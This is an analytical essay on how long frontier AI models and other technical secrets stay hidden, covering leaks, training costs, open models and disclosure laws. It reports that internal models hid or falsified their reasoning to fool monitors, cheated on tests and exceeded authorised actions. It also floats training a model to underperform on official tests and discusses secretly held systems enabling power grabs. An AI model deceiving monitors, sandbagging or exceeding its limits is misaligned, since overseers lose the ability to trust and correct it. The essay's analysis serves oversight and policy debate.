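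The public heard of Mythos 30 days later, on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, traces the leak to the software behind Anthropic's blog, which made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. Someone had not changed it, so anyone could search nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, found the files separately. When *Fortune* told Anthropic about them, the company closed off the search and confirmed that it was testing its most capable model so far.

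This accident looks real rather than staged for publicity. The files included a document about an employee's parental leave and plans for a private retreat for European chief executives. The draft also seems to have been unfinished. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of it that later surfaced online, one calling the model Mythos and the other calling it Capybara but still using "Mythos" in the subtitle.

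The draft described the model as larger and more intelligent than Opus, until then Anthropic's best line of models. It claimed much higher scores in coding, reasoning and cybersecurity, and said the model was very expensive to run. Neither Nolan nor The Decoder quotes any scores or the model's size from the draft. Anthropic published detailed results on 7 April, 12 days after the leak, so the accident probably brought the news forward by only a week or two.

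Thirty days is a low estimate of how long Mythos stayed secret, because the model existed before 24 February. But some outsiders may have learned of it before 26 March. A few customers were already testing the model, and it is unclear how long the files had been open. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service could have read them first and said nothing.

The wider public waited longer to use a model of this class. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic released one, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after wide internal use of Mythos began.

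### GPT-4 and seven months of rumours

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. During those months, OpenAI hid whether the model was finished and how good it was. The project's existence was hardly a secret, since many people expected GPT-3 to have a successor.

Talk about the model began almost at once. Analytics India Magazine mentions a tweet about it by the technology blogger Robert Scoble on 20 August 2022. In a November newsletter, *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley*, Romero (2022) wrote that OpenAI had been "super shy" about the model for two years but that people had been talking for months.

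OpenAI's partner Microsoft then revealed more. In February 2023 it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that ran on an early version of GPT-4, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT-4*, so the public could talk to the model a month before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft's German branch also told people that GPT-4 was coming "next week", according to a headline in *‘GPT-4’ directory*, a list of coverage.

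OpenAI had known roughly what to expect even before training finished. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that its researchers trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted this curve to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, L is a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and a, b and c are constants. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, the researchers used the curve to predict its final L very accurately, although none of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth as much computing. They also predicted fairly well how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. A company can therefore have a secret forecast of a model's capability before it has the model, and an employee can leak that forecast.

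GPT-4 also roughly shows how far an internal model can be ahead of publicly available ones. Before its release, the best OpenAI model available to the public was GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. The scores below come from the GPT-4 technical report. Each score for the SAT, an American university entrance test, is the sum of the test's two parts.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
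| Simulated bar exam for lawyers | About the 90th percentile | About the 10th percentile |
| SAT, out of 1,600 | 1,410 | 1,260 |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| Short programming problems | 67.0% | 48.1% |

OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 until its release, so the model may have been weaker in August 2022. But OpenAI found that most of GPT-4's ability in exams came from the first and largest stage of training, and that later fine-tuning made no difference on average to its multiple-choice results, so the gap probably existed for most of the seven months. Few outsiders could have guessed from GPT-3.5's bar exam result that its successor would beat most human candidates.

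### Rumours that were wrong

Some rumours about GPT-4 were much too specific. *GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary* (Roose, 2023) recalls three that went round San Francisco before the launch: that the model had 100 trillion parameters, that it had got a perfect 1,600 on the SAT, and that an OpenAI employee had called it as smart as a college graduate. The SAT rumour was false, since OpenAI reported a score of 1,410. The college graduate comparison is too vague to check, but it was probably the most useful of the three.

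GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, another name for a model's weights, so 100 trillion would have been more than 500 times as many. Before GPT-4 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a widely shared graphic about it "complete bullshit", according to the newsletter ThePrompt. He added that people were "begging to be disappointed", and *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4* reports that he would not confirm that the model would come out that year.

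OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and its chief executive's denial is weak evidence, but arithmetic gives a stronger reason to doubt that the model had 100 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, that many parameters would take up 200 terabytes. The best AI chips of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model would have filled 2,500 of them. It is very hard to believe that Microsoft was running a model that large in a free chatbot.

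### Q*, Astra and the wider pattern

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. On 22 November, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* that several researchers had written to the board before his removal about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Their story relied on two unnamed people. Hetzner (2023) identifies the secret project as Q*.

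Other press accounts disputed that the board had ever received the letter. Outsiders popularly guessed from the name that Q* combined Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of actions from rewards, with A*, a method of searching for the shortest path. Many people think Q* led to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI first released in September 2024. If so, the leak came about ten months before the product, and the sources were right that OpenAI had made a real advance, although o1 did not threaten humanity.

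OpenAI was the source of much of the early news about GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that the model had reached that level and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. The release began two days later.

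The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

| Model or project | Earliest known internal date | First known public report | How it came out | Company confirmation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 20 August 2022 | Rumours, then Microsoft | March 2023 | March 2023 |
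| Q* | Before 17 November 2023 | 22 November 2023 | Two people who spoke to Reuters | Not known | September 2024, if it became o1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (wide internal use) | 26 March 2026 | Accidental publication | 26 March 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not known | By 7 August 2026 | The company's own statement, as far as is known | By 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 |
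| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | By 28 September 2026 | Press report | Not known | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |

No competitor exposed any of these models. Competitors may have known about some of them, but a company that learns a rival's secret has little reason to publish it. The closest case is Microsoft's indiscretion about GPT-4, but Microsoft was a partner that wanted to sell the model.

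OpenAI's staff evidently talk to reporters often, so anything its chief executive, Altman, tells the whole company is likely to become public. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Shines in Coding Tasks* (Palazzolo, 2025) described the reaction of someone who had used GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed reports that another OpenAI model, codenamed Spud, had finished the first stage of training and that Altman had told staff it could "really accelerate the economy". Two people told Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati what Altman had said to employees at a question-and-answer session about releasing GPT-5.6.

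Most of these leaks concerned models that the company was about to sell. A launch involves marketing staff, early customers, business partners and a written announcement, which blog software can expose. A developer that never meant to release its model would need none of these, so the 30 days for Mythos probably understate how long a covert project could last. Q* is the better comparison because it was research that was not close to launch, but nobody has said when it began.

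### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had made rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and that recent results had shocked researchers. In internal tests the models had become difficult, and in some cases perhaps impossible, to contain.

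Part of the problem was that the companies could no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning. Developers have a model write out its reasoning before it acts so that a monitor can catch plans to break a rule. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false account to satisfy the monitor. Training also rewards models for passing tests, and the more capable ones had become better at cheating.

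Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers might then get products for business, science or mathematics without access to the full model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers see risks even in testing and using such models internally. If the companies keep these models internal, outsiders will lose their main way of checking how capable the best models are.

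In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

There is good evidence that stronger internal models exist, because both companies had already published mathematical results from them. It is much less clear how much stronger they are. Mills gives no test scores, and "far more powerful" could describe a gap like the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or something much larger. She also does not say when the companies finished training the models, so it is unclear from her report how long they had been secret. People familiar with a debate about a model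 have not necessarily used it, and several may have heard the same story from the same team.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are unnamed and that no executive responds to their accusation of putting profit before safety. It also quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who says the mood among people he knows at AI laboratories began to change in June. Curran's remark fits Mills's account but is only one person's impression.

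Even if only five of the two dozen people who talked worked at Anthropic, that would be about one employee in a thousand, more than 200 times the yearly rate that Grimes assumed in his leak formula. His formula also assumes that people decide independently to talk, but many of these people seem to have shared the same fear, so their decisions probably weren't independent. Staff also talked about Q* during a fight over who should run OpenAI, so a company's secrets may be safe only while its employees trust the management.

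### Do the companies want people to know?

A developer can gain from hints that it has a powerful unreleased system, because investors may pay more for its shares and talented researchers may want to join. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, notes that Mills's story appeared days after Anthropic raised $94 billion by selling shares to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI were also asking competitors to accept common limits on AI development. Sceptics suspect that frightening stories help the leading companies keep newcomers out.

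The suspicion is reasonable about official statements, and it may also apply to some of what Altman tells his staff, if he expects them to repeat it. It fits the Axios story less well, because the sources accused their own executives of being out of touch, and some wanted to stop the training on which the companies' future income depends. IBTimes UK also reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time before the market opened that morning, though possibly for other reasons.

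Companies can also announce their progress themselves. Two days before the Axios story, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how the company's training was progressing, along with a proposal for common limits. A reader who trusted OpenAI to choose the figures fairly could probably learn more about its internal work from them than from anonymous remarks.

### What stayed inside

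Outsiders have found it much harder to learn how a model was made than to learn that it exists. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a common design trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback, but omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, how OpenAI assembled the data and the details of training. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason for withholding this information, and that safety would become a more important reason as models grew more capable. Unconfirmed claims about GPT-4's size and design circulated later in 2023.

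Anthropic also said little about how it made Mythos. The model's system card has more than 240 pages, mostly about tests and behaviour, and covers the training data and process in a few paragraphs. The leaked draft would have been little help to an engineer trying to build the same model.

This difference has several likely causes. A reporter can explain to readers that a company has a powerful new model, but few readers would care about the settings of a training run. An employee worried about safety has a reason to reveal that a model behaves badly, but no reason to reveal how to build it. The method is also too long and complicated to pass on in a short conversation. Competitors want it, but they can learn it by hiring the people who know it, which leaves no trace in the press. The public record is therefore weak evidence of how well the companies have kept their methods from one another.

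It is even weaker evidence about models that nobody outside has heard of, which is the same gap that Hagen pointed out in Grimes's cases. Statisticians would call these cases censored, because the secret was still intact when observation ended. Suppose a company has trained ten strong models, and the public learned of five within a month but has never heard of the others. Looking only at the five known models would give the false impression that the company's secrets last less than a month.

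## Secrets kept by companies and by individuals

Companies and individuals cannot imprison people who reveal their secrets, as governments could during the Cold War. Some have still kept technical secrets for years, and one family of doctors kept an invention to itself for about a century. An individual building a general AI system in secret would probably find it harder to pay for the project than to keep it secret.

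### A phone, a diesel engine and a trading fund

According to iMore's *"Project Purple" and the pre-history of the iPhone*, Apple began working on a tablet computer in 2003. In late 2004 a software executive, Scott Forstall, started recruiting people to work on a phone. BGR's *The Untold Story Behind The Creation Of Apple's First iPhone* describes his team as "shockingly small". Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, let nobody from outside the company join it, and Apple locked down a whole floor with cameras and keycards, as Communications of the ACM reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Samsung v. Apple* says that Forstall put a sign reading "Fight Club" on the door, after the film about a club whose members may not mention it.

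Apple also separated its employees from one another. According to 9to5Mac, former engineer Terry Lambert said that when he joined the project, he had to sign one secrecy agreement before he could see a second, which contained the code name. Apple gave different groups different code names, so a name that appeared in the press would presumably have shown where the leak came from.

Apple announced the phone in January 2007, a little over two years after Forstall began recruiting. Rumours had circulated for years, so few people were surprised that Apple had made a phone, but many fans had imagined something like an iPod with a dial pad. The secrecy therefore protected the design and what the phone could do, much as it did with the stealth aircraft, but largely failed to hide that the project existed. Apple may not have minded, since the Computer History Museum's *Creating Magic* notes that secrecy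 made customers more curious as well as keeping the work from competitors.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with hidden software that cheated on emissions tests, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software turned the pollution controls on when regulators tested a car and off when someone drove it on the road. The local news site SFBay reported that the cars sometimes released 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers began planning the fraud in 2006 and began using it in 2009, and the company admitted it in September 2015.

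It is unclear how many people knew about Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. The Justice Department indicted six executives and employees, some of whom had worked in quality management and product safety. An outside engineering firm, IAV, also pleaded guilty to helping design and test the software, so the secret had spread to at least two companies. It still lasted for more than six years while the software was in use. Researchers at West Virginia University began to expose it when they measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesels on the road instead of in a laboratory. Regulators then pressed the company for more than a year before it confessed.

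Volkswagen hid both the method and the cars' true performance, even though hundreds of thousands of customers owned the cars. An AI company could try something similar by training a model to do badly on official tests. Outsiders could eventually catch the company, as the researchers caught Volkswagen, but only if it had released the model, because they cannot test an internal one.

For decades, the investment firm Renaissance Technologies has kept only its method secret. It has never hidden that it exists or that it makes a lot of money. When Bloomberg profiled its founder, Jim Simons, he was running the world's biggest hedge fund firm. Employees sign contracts that forbid them to take its algorithms elsewhere, and they can invest in its Medallion fund, which is closed to outsiders. An employee who sells the method to a rival risks a lawsuit and gives up a share in an extraordinarily profitable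 fund.

These measures may have failed at least once. Renaissance accused two former employees of using its algorithms to build a trading system for a rival, Millennium Partners, which paid $20 million to settle in 2007, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), by Renaissance's law firm, Cravath. A settlement does not prove the accusation, but if it was true, a competitor learned part of the method and almost none of it became public.

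Of the three companies, Renaissance most resembles an AI developer that openly has a powerful system but hides how it works. Renaissance had an advantage that AI developers lack, because its Medallion fund could make money without serving customers. A general AI system that was good at trading could give a small group the same advantage, but only after the group had built it.

### A proof and a pair of forceps

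Andrew Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton, spent seven years secretly trying to prove Fermat's last theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In the 1980s Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from another conjecture. Wiles told Plus, a mathematics magazine, that he then "dropped everything and started working on Fermat straight away".

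Wiles worked alone in his attic. He confided only in his wife because he feared that news of the attempt would attract too much attention and make him lose focus, according to the Abel Prize (2016) biography. Near the end, he also told a colleague, Nick Katz, who checked part of the argument. In June 1993 he gave three lectures in Cambridge under a title that did not mention Fermat, and revealed the proof twenty minutes into the third, as Nautilus (2015) describes.

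Wiles hid the existence of his project, which none of the three companies fully managed. He needed no equipment beyond what any mathematician has, and his university was already paying him. Few rivals were working on the problem, since most mathematicians thought it unlikely to produce results. But secrecy also left him with few people to catch mistakes. Other mathematicians soon found a serious gap in the proof, and Wiles needed about another year and the help of a former student to repair it. Someone building an AI system alone would also have few people to catch mistakes, some of which could be dangerous.

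The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in England, kept the obstetric forceps secret for much longer while using them in their work. One of them had invented the instrument, which grips a baby's head during a difficult birth. White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps*, dates the invention to the first half of the 1600s and says other doctors generally learned of it only in the first half of the 1700s. Donaldson (1912), in *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps*, writes that the family used it for three or four generations. Greene, in *Forceps Delivery*, gives only half a century of secrecy, but also says the forceps were not generally known until about 1753. The secret more likely lasted about a century.

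The Chamberlens were open about having a secret. They claimed to deliver babies faster and more safely than others could, and one of them drafted a petition offering to reveal the method to the House of Commons for money. Gooch reports in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* that a later resident of the family's house in Essex found the petition and two bags of instruments under a trapdoor in a closet.

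Selling the secret was difficult because buyers wanted proof. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to sell it and tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician. Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past* that he failed and the patient died of a ruptured uterus. Phillips thinks the family will never be forgiven for withholding the forceps from women who needed them. The owner of a secret AI system could profit more easily by selling the work it does without showing anyone the system.

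### What frontier training costs

Wiles could work in an attic, but a frontier project has to pay for a great deal of computing. The largest training run with a public estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In a separate analysis, it estimates that the run took 246 million hours of H100 chip time and cost $490 million. With 100,000 chips, this would take about 100 days. These figures are uncertain because they rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

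The newest models have probably cost more. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest final training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 each year from 2016. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the most expensive run of late 2026 would cost roughly $1.5 billion.

The final run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the final runs' shares were about 12% and 23%. If the share for a model like Grok 4 were between 10% and 23%, all the computing used to develop it would cost between $2 billion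 and $5 billion, not counting researchers' salaries.

A very rich person could pay this bill, and more people could fund something smaller. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu suggest that such companies can save money by learning from leading companies which ideas work, though they think their three examples are too few to show it.

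A developer that tries to keep up with the leaders cheaply by training on their models' outputs can be detected. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. A covert project would have to do without such data, hide its identity well, or collect much less of it.

### How fast the cost falls

Researchers disagree about how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reduction by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of a factor of about 3 to 4 each year.

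Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to the computing used in training, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computing, and b measures how good its training methods are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about 6.

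This result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families imply 4- to 5-fold annual gains, and the third implies 20-fold gains. The full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research group MIRI, gives an even higher estimate. It draws a line through the models that needed the least computing for their capability, and finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues' central estimate also rose, from 6 to 9 times a year, when they looked only at the models with the best methods. This kind of progress probably matters most to a small developer, which can copy the most efficient methods instead of the largest models.

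Epoch AI warns that all these estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than algorithms. An individual can read about a new algorithm for free, but good data may be expensive or secret.

Suppose a rich individual has $10 million to spend on training a model as capable as Grok 4. The cost of the final run has to fall from $490 million, a factor of 49. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, this takes ln 49 / ln g years. The last column includes the cost of experiments. It assumes that the final run is 10% of the total, as at OpenAI, which raises the starting cost to $4.9 billion. The calculation ignores falling chip prices, which would shorten the wait.

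| Yearly gain, g | Basis | Years until the final run costs $10 million | Years if experiments are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | Typical older estimate | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 16 | Low end of MIRI's range | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60 | High end of MIRI's range | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With a threefold gain each year, the final run would fit within the budget in early 2029. The highest estimate implies that it already did in mid-2026.

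Leading developers would keep advancing in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold each year. After three and a half years, the individual would have caught up with Grok 4, a model from 2025. If the growth continued over that time, the leaders would be using about 300 times as much computing as Grok 4 did, and they would also have better methods.

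If a general AI system needs only a fixed level of skill, an individual could still build one eventually. If training costs fall threefold each year, a system that cost ten times as much to train as Grok 4 would come within the same budget about two years later than Grok 4. But leading companies would probably have built one years earlier. Falling costs therefore make an individual more likely to have a secret general AI system someday, but not much more likely to be the first to have one.

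### A cheap new idea

An individual could build general AI first by finding a much better method. The human brain shows that learning can be far more efficient than in current models. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 5,000 kilowatt-hours over its first thirty years, while training Grok 4 used about 310 million kilowatt-hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because much of the brain's design had already evolved, but a gap of about 60,000 times leaves a lot of room for improvement.

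Past progress also came largely from a few big ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods to see which changes had mattered, and found that most had little effect. They attribute 72% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which is behind today's language models.

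The same experiments show why one person might miss such an idea. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM kept growing with scale. It needed about an eighth of the computing to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress between 2012 and 2023 made large models about 3,400 times more efficient, but very small ones perhaps only 20 times. A great idea can therefore look only good in a small test, and they point out that it could even make small models worse. Their experiments were small, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

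Someone with a large budget would have less trouble with this. The $10 million run in the example would use about 10²⁵ operations, hundreds of times more than the largest models in the extrapolation. But that person would be competing with companies that have thousands of employees and can test ideas at much larger scales. Anyone working on more efficient AI today has many more rivals than Wiles had during his seven years. One person could still make a secret breakthrough, but it seems unlikely to come before the companies find something comparable.

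### Starting from an open model

Starting from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would be much cheaper. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's overall capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a wider gap in some areas, including 6–7 months for cyber tasks and about 7 months for a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly.

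The newsletter Interconnects cautions that such comparisons use simple, standard test set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. The gap in practice could therefore differ. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

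If somebody releases an open-weight general AI system, thousands of people could use it without telling anyone. Running such a model privately is affordable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on 13 H100 chips. Renting 16 of them at $2 an hour each would cost about $280,000 a year. The chips would use far too little power for a satellite to detect, and downloading a popular model would not arouse suspicion.

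But everybody else could download the same model. To have something that others lack, an individual would need to improve it by more than the leaders improve in four to seven months. Open models probably trail the companies' internal models by longer, something like 7 to 16 months if companies typically keep a new capability to themselves for three to nine months, as AI Futures Project guesses. Developers could also stop publishing weights once their models become dangerous or valuable enough, which would leave the individual with an increasingly outdated model to work from.

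### Using an employer's computers

An employee of an AI company already has access to the chips, the methods and perhaps the best existing model. An employee who trained a model at work would not need to buy anything, and the training would take place in a data centre that everybody already knows about.

With current methods, though, a frontier run is too big for one employee to hide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. Colleagues who wanted those chips would ask where they had gone. An insider who took 1,000 H100s would need 28 years to repeat Grok 4's run. A chief executive could reserve enough chips under a false project name, but would need engineers to keep the run going, so a group would have to keep the secret.

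Better efficiency would change this. Once a comparable run costs $10 million, it will take about 5 million chip-hours at $2 each, which 1,000 H100s could supply in seven months. Those chips would be 0.1% of the total at a company with a million, and an employee might be able to pass the run off as an ordinary experiment.

An insider who only wants to use a powerful system has little reason to train one. Copying the weights of an internal model, or giving it private tasks during working hours, would take far less computing. Private tasks are probably harder to detect than copying, because the model stays on the company's computers and the employee already has permission to use it. As the Medicare break-in showed, a company may not quickly notice everything its models do. But the employer might still find the misuse in its records months later, and the employee would lose access on leaving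 the company or when the company replaced the model.

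## Reasons and legal duties to disclose

Many technical secrets ended because their keepers chose to reveal them. The Pentagon released a photograph of the F-117, and North Korea showed its centrifuge hall to American visitors. An AI company can similarly choose whether to reveal an internal model, though by December 2026 a few laws restricted that choice. These laws mostly require the company to inform a government office, which must then keep the information confidential.

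### What a company gains from announcing or hiding a model

The most obvious reason to announce a model is to sell it. Suppose a company has a million chips and customers would pay $4 an hour for each chip running the new model. Selling access would bring in about $2.9 billion a month. The company would give up that money only if it thought the chips were worth more for its own research. This becomes more likely as models get better at AI research, so the incentive to release a model could weaken just when outsiders would most want to know about it. But a company with purchase commitments as large as Anthropic's can't go without customers for long.

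A company can also announce what a model has done without selling it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their mathematical results in the autumn of 2026. This impresses investors and possible recruits, and reveals little about the method. But competitors learn that the achievement is possible, and may spend more on trying to match it.

A private company can brief investors under a confidentiality agreement without announcing anything publicly. Once a company sells shares to the public, American securities law requires it to disclose certain important facts and to avoid statements that are misleading because of what they leave out, but it doesn't have to announce every research result. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over half-truths, but not over pure silence. A listed AI company could probably say nothing about a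 better internal model, but it could not safely tell investors that its best model was the one on sale.

Employees who know about an important unannounced model also cannot legally trade the company's shares on that knowledge. Those who want to sell shares therefore have a reason to want the model announced.

A company may still prefer to keep a general AI system secret because it fears competitors, thieves or government interference, or because it wants to keep the system's benefits to itself. These reasons matter most to a company that already has enough money and expects its lead to grow.

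### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in April 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He thought there was a good chance that someone would train AGI before 2030. He expected that, by default, its developers would keep it secret for some months while using it to build more powerful successors.

Kokotajlo's safety argument starts from how few people would know about the system. Only a few dozen would check whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. Some failures would lead the system to hide its own faults, and if it were very capable, even one such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo therefore thought the most likely outcome was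 a system with the wrong goals whose owners believed it had the right ones. He gave rough percentages for the different failures, but they are hard to use because their labels do not match his list and they add up to only 95%.

He also argued that secrecy would be dangerous even if the system worked as intended. The few people in control could use the system to take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might hold on to power because they feared being tried for their earlier reckless decisions.

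Kokotajlo previously opposed openness because he thought that announcing progress would start a race, and that somebody who neglected safety or wanted power would win it. He changed his mind because he came to think that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway. He expected the Chinese government to find out regardless, so he thought secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed.

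Kokotajlo proposed that companies promise not to train AGI in secret, and that voluntary commitments and regulation make the promise hard to break. Once a model reached certain test scores, its developer would publish the best results of its internal models. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The company would also publish its argument that the system was safe, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. He hoped this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the system.

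The point about China is plausible, given what Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb. But disclosure could speed up China's work even if its spies already knew the secret. Chinese leaders who had dismissed the spies' reports as exaggeration might believe published test results and then spend much more on catching up.

Kokotajlo's argument is weaker when applied to other American companies, which have no intelligence service comparable to the Soviet Union's. Published results would show them which lines of research were working and help them raise money. Outside access would also let some of them train on the model's outputs. These are good reasons for a company not to disclose if its competitors don't. They are weaker reasons to oppose a rule requiring every company to disclose, unless a closer race would make all of them spend less on safety. Nobody knows whether it would, and much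 of the disagreement depends on this.

Giving 10,000 people access also creates a risk of misuse, though monitoring and limits on each person's use of the model would reduce it. Publicity does not by itself spread power, because the same small group would still choose the system's goals. It would only let other people object in time, but that still seems valuable.

### What regulators learn about internal models

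None of the main AI laws requires the public results that Kokotajlo wanted. The table shows what four jurisdictions require of a large company for a model it uses only internally.

| Jurisdiction | What the company must report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | The company's general safety framework |
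| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The company's general safety framework |
| Illinois | The same | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency | The framework, plus a redacted audit report once audits begin in 2028 |
| European Union | Notice that a model has passed a computing threshold, if the law applies to it | European Commission | Possibly the model's name on a list |

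California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must send their summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need may see them.

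A company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes the model available for outsiders to use, and giving it to outside testers does not count. The confidential summaries that companies send to officials cover catastrophic risk rather than ability. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. A company could therefore have a general AI system, judge it safe, and send officials a summary that barely described what it could do.

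The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made reasonably and in good faith, so it restricts cover stories more than silence.

An earlier version of the bill would have made more information public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure rules and required the confidential summaries instead. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026.

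The revenue threshold leaves a large gap for covert projects. A company that is funded by investors and sells nothing is not a large frontier developer, however powerful its model, unless its affiliates have enough revenue. It would have to report serious incidents to the state but would not have to submit summaries about internal use. The computing threshold will also matter more as training becomes more efficient. A $10 million training run today uses only about a tenth of the threshold number of operations. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but changing them would still require legislation.

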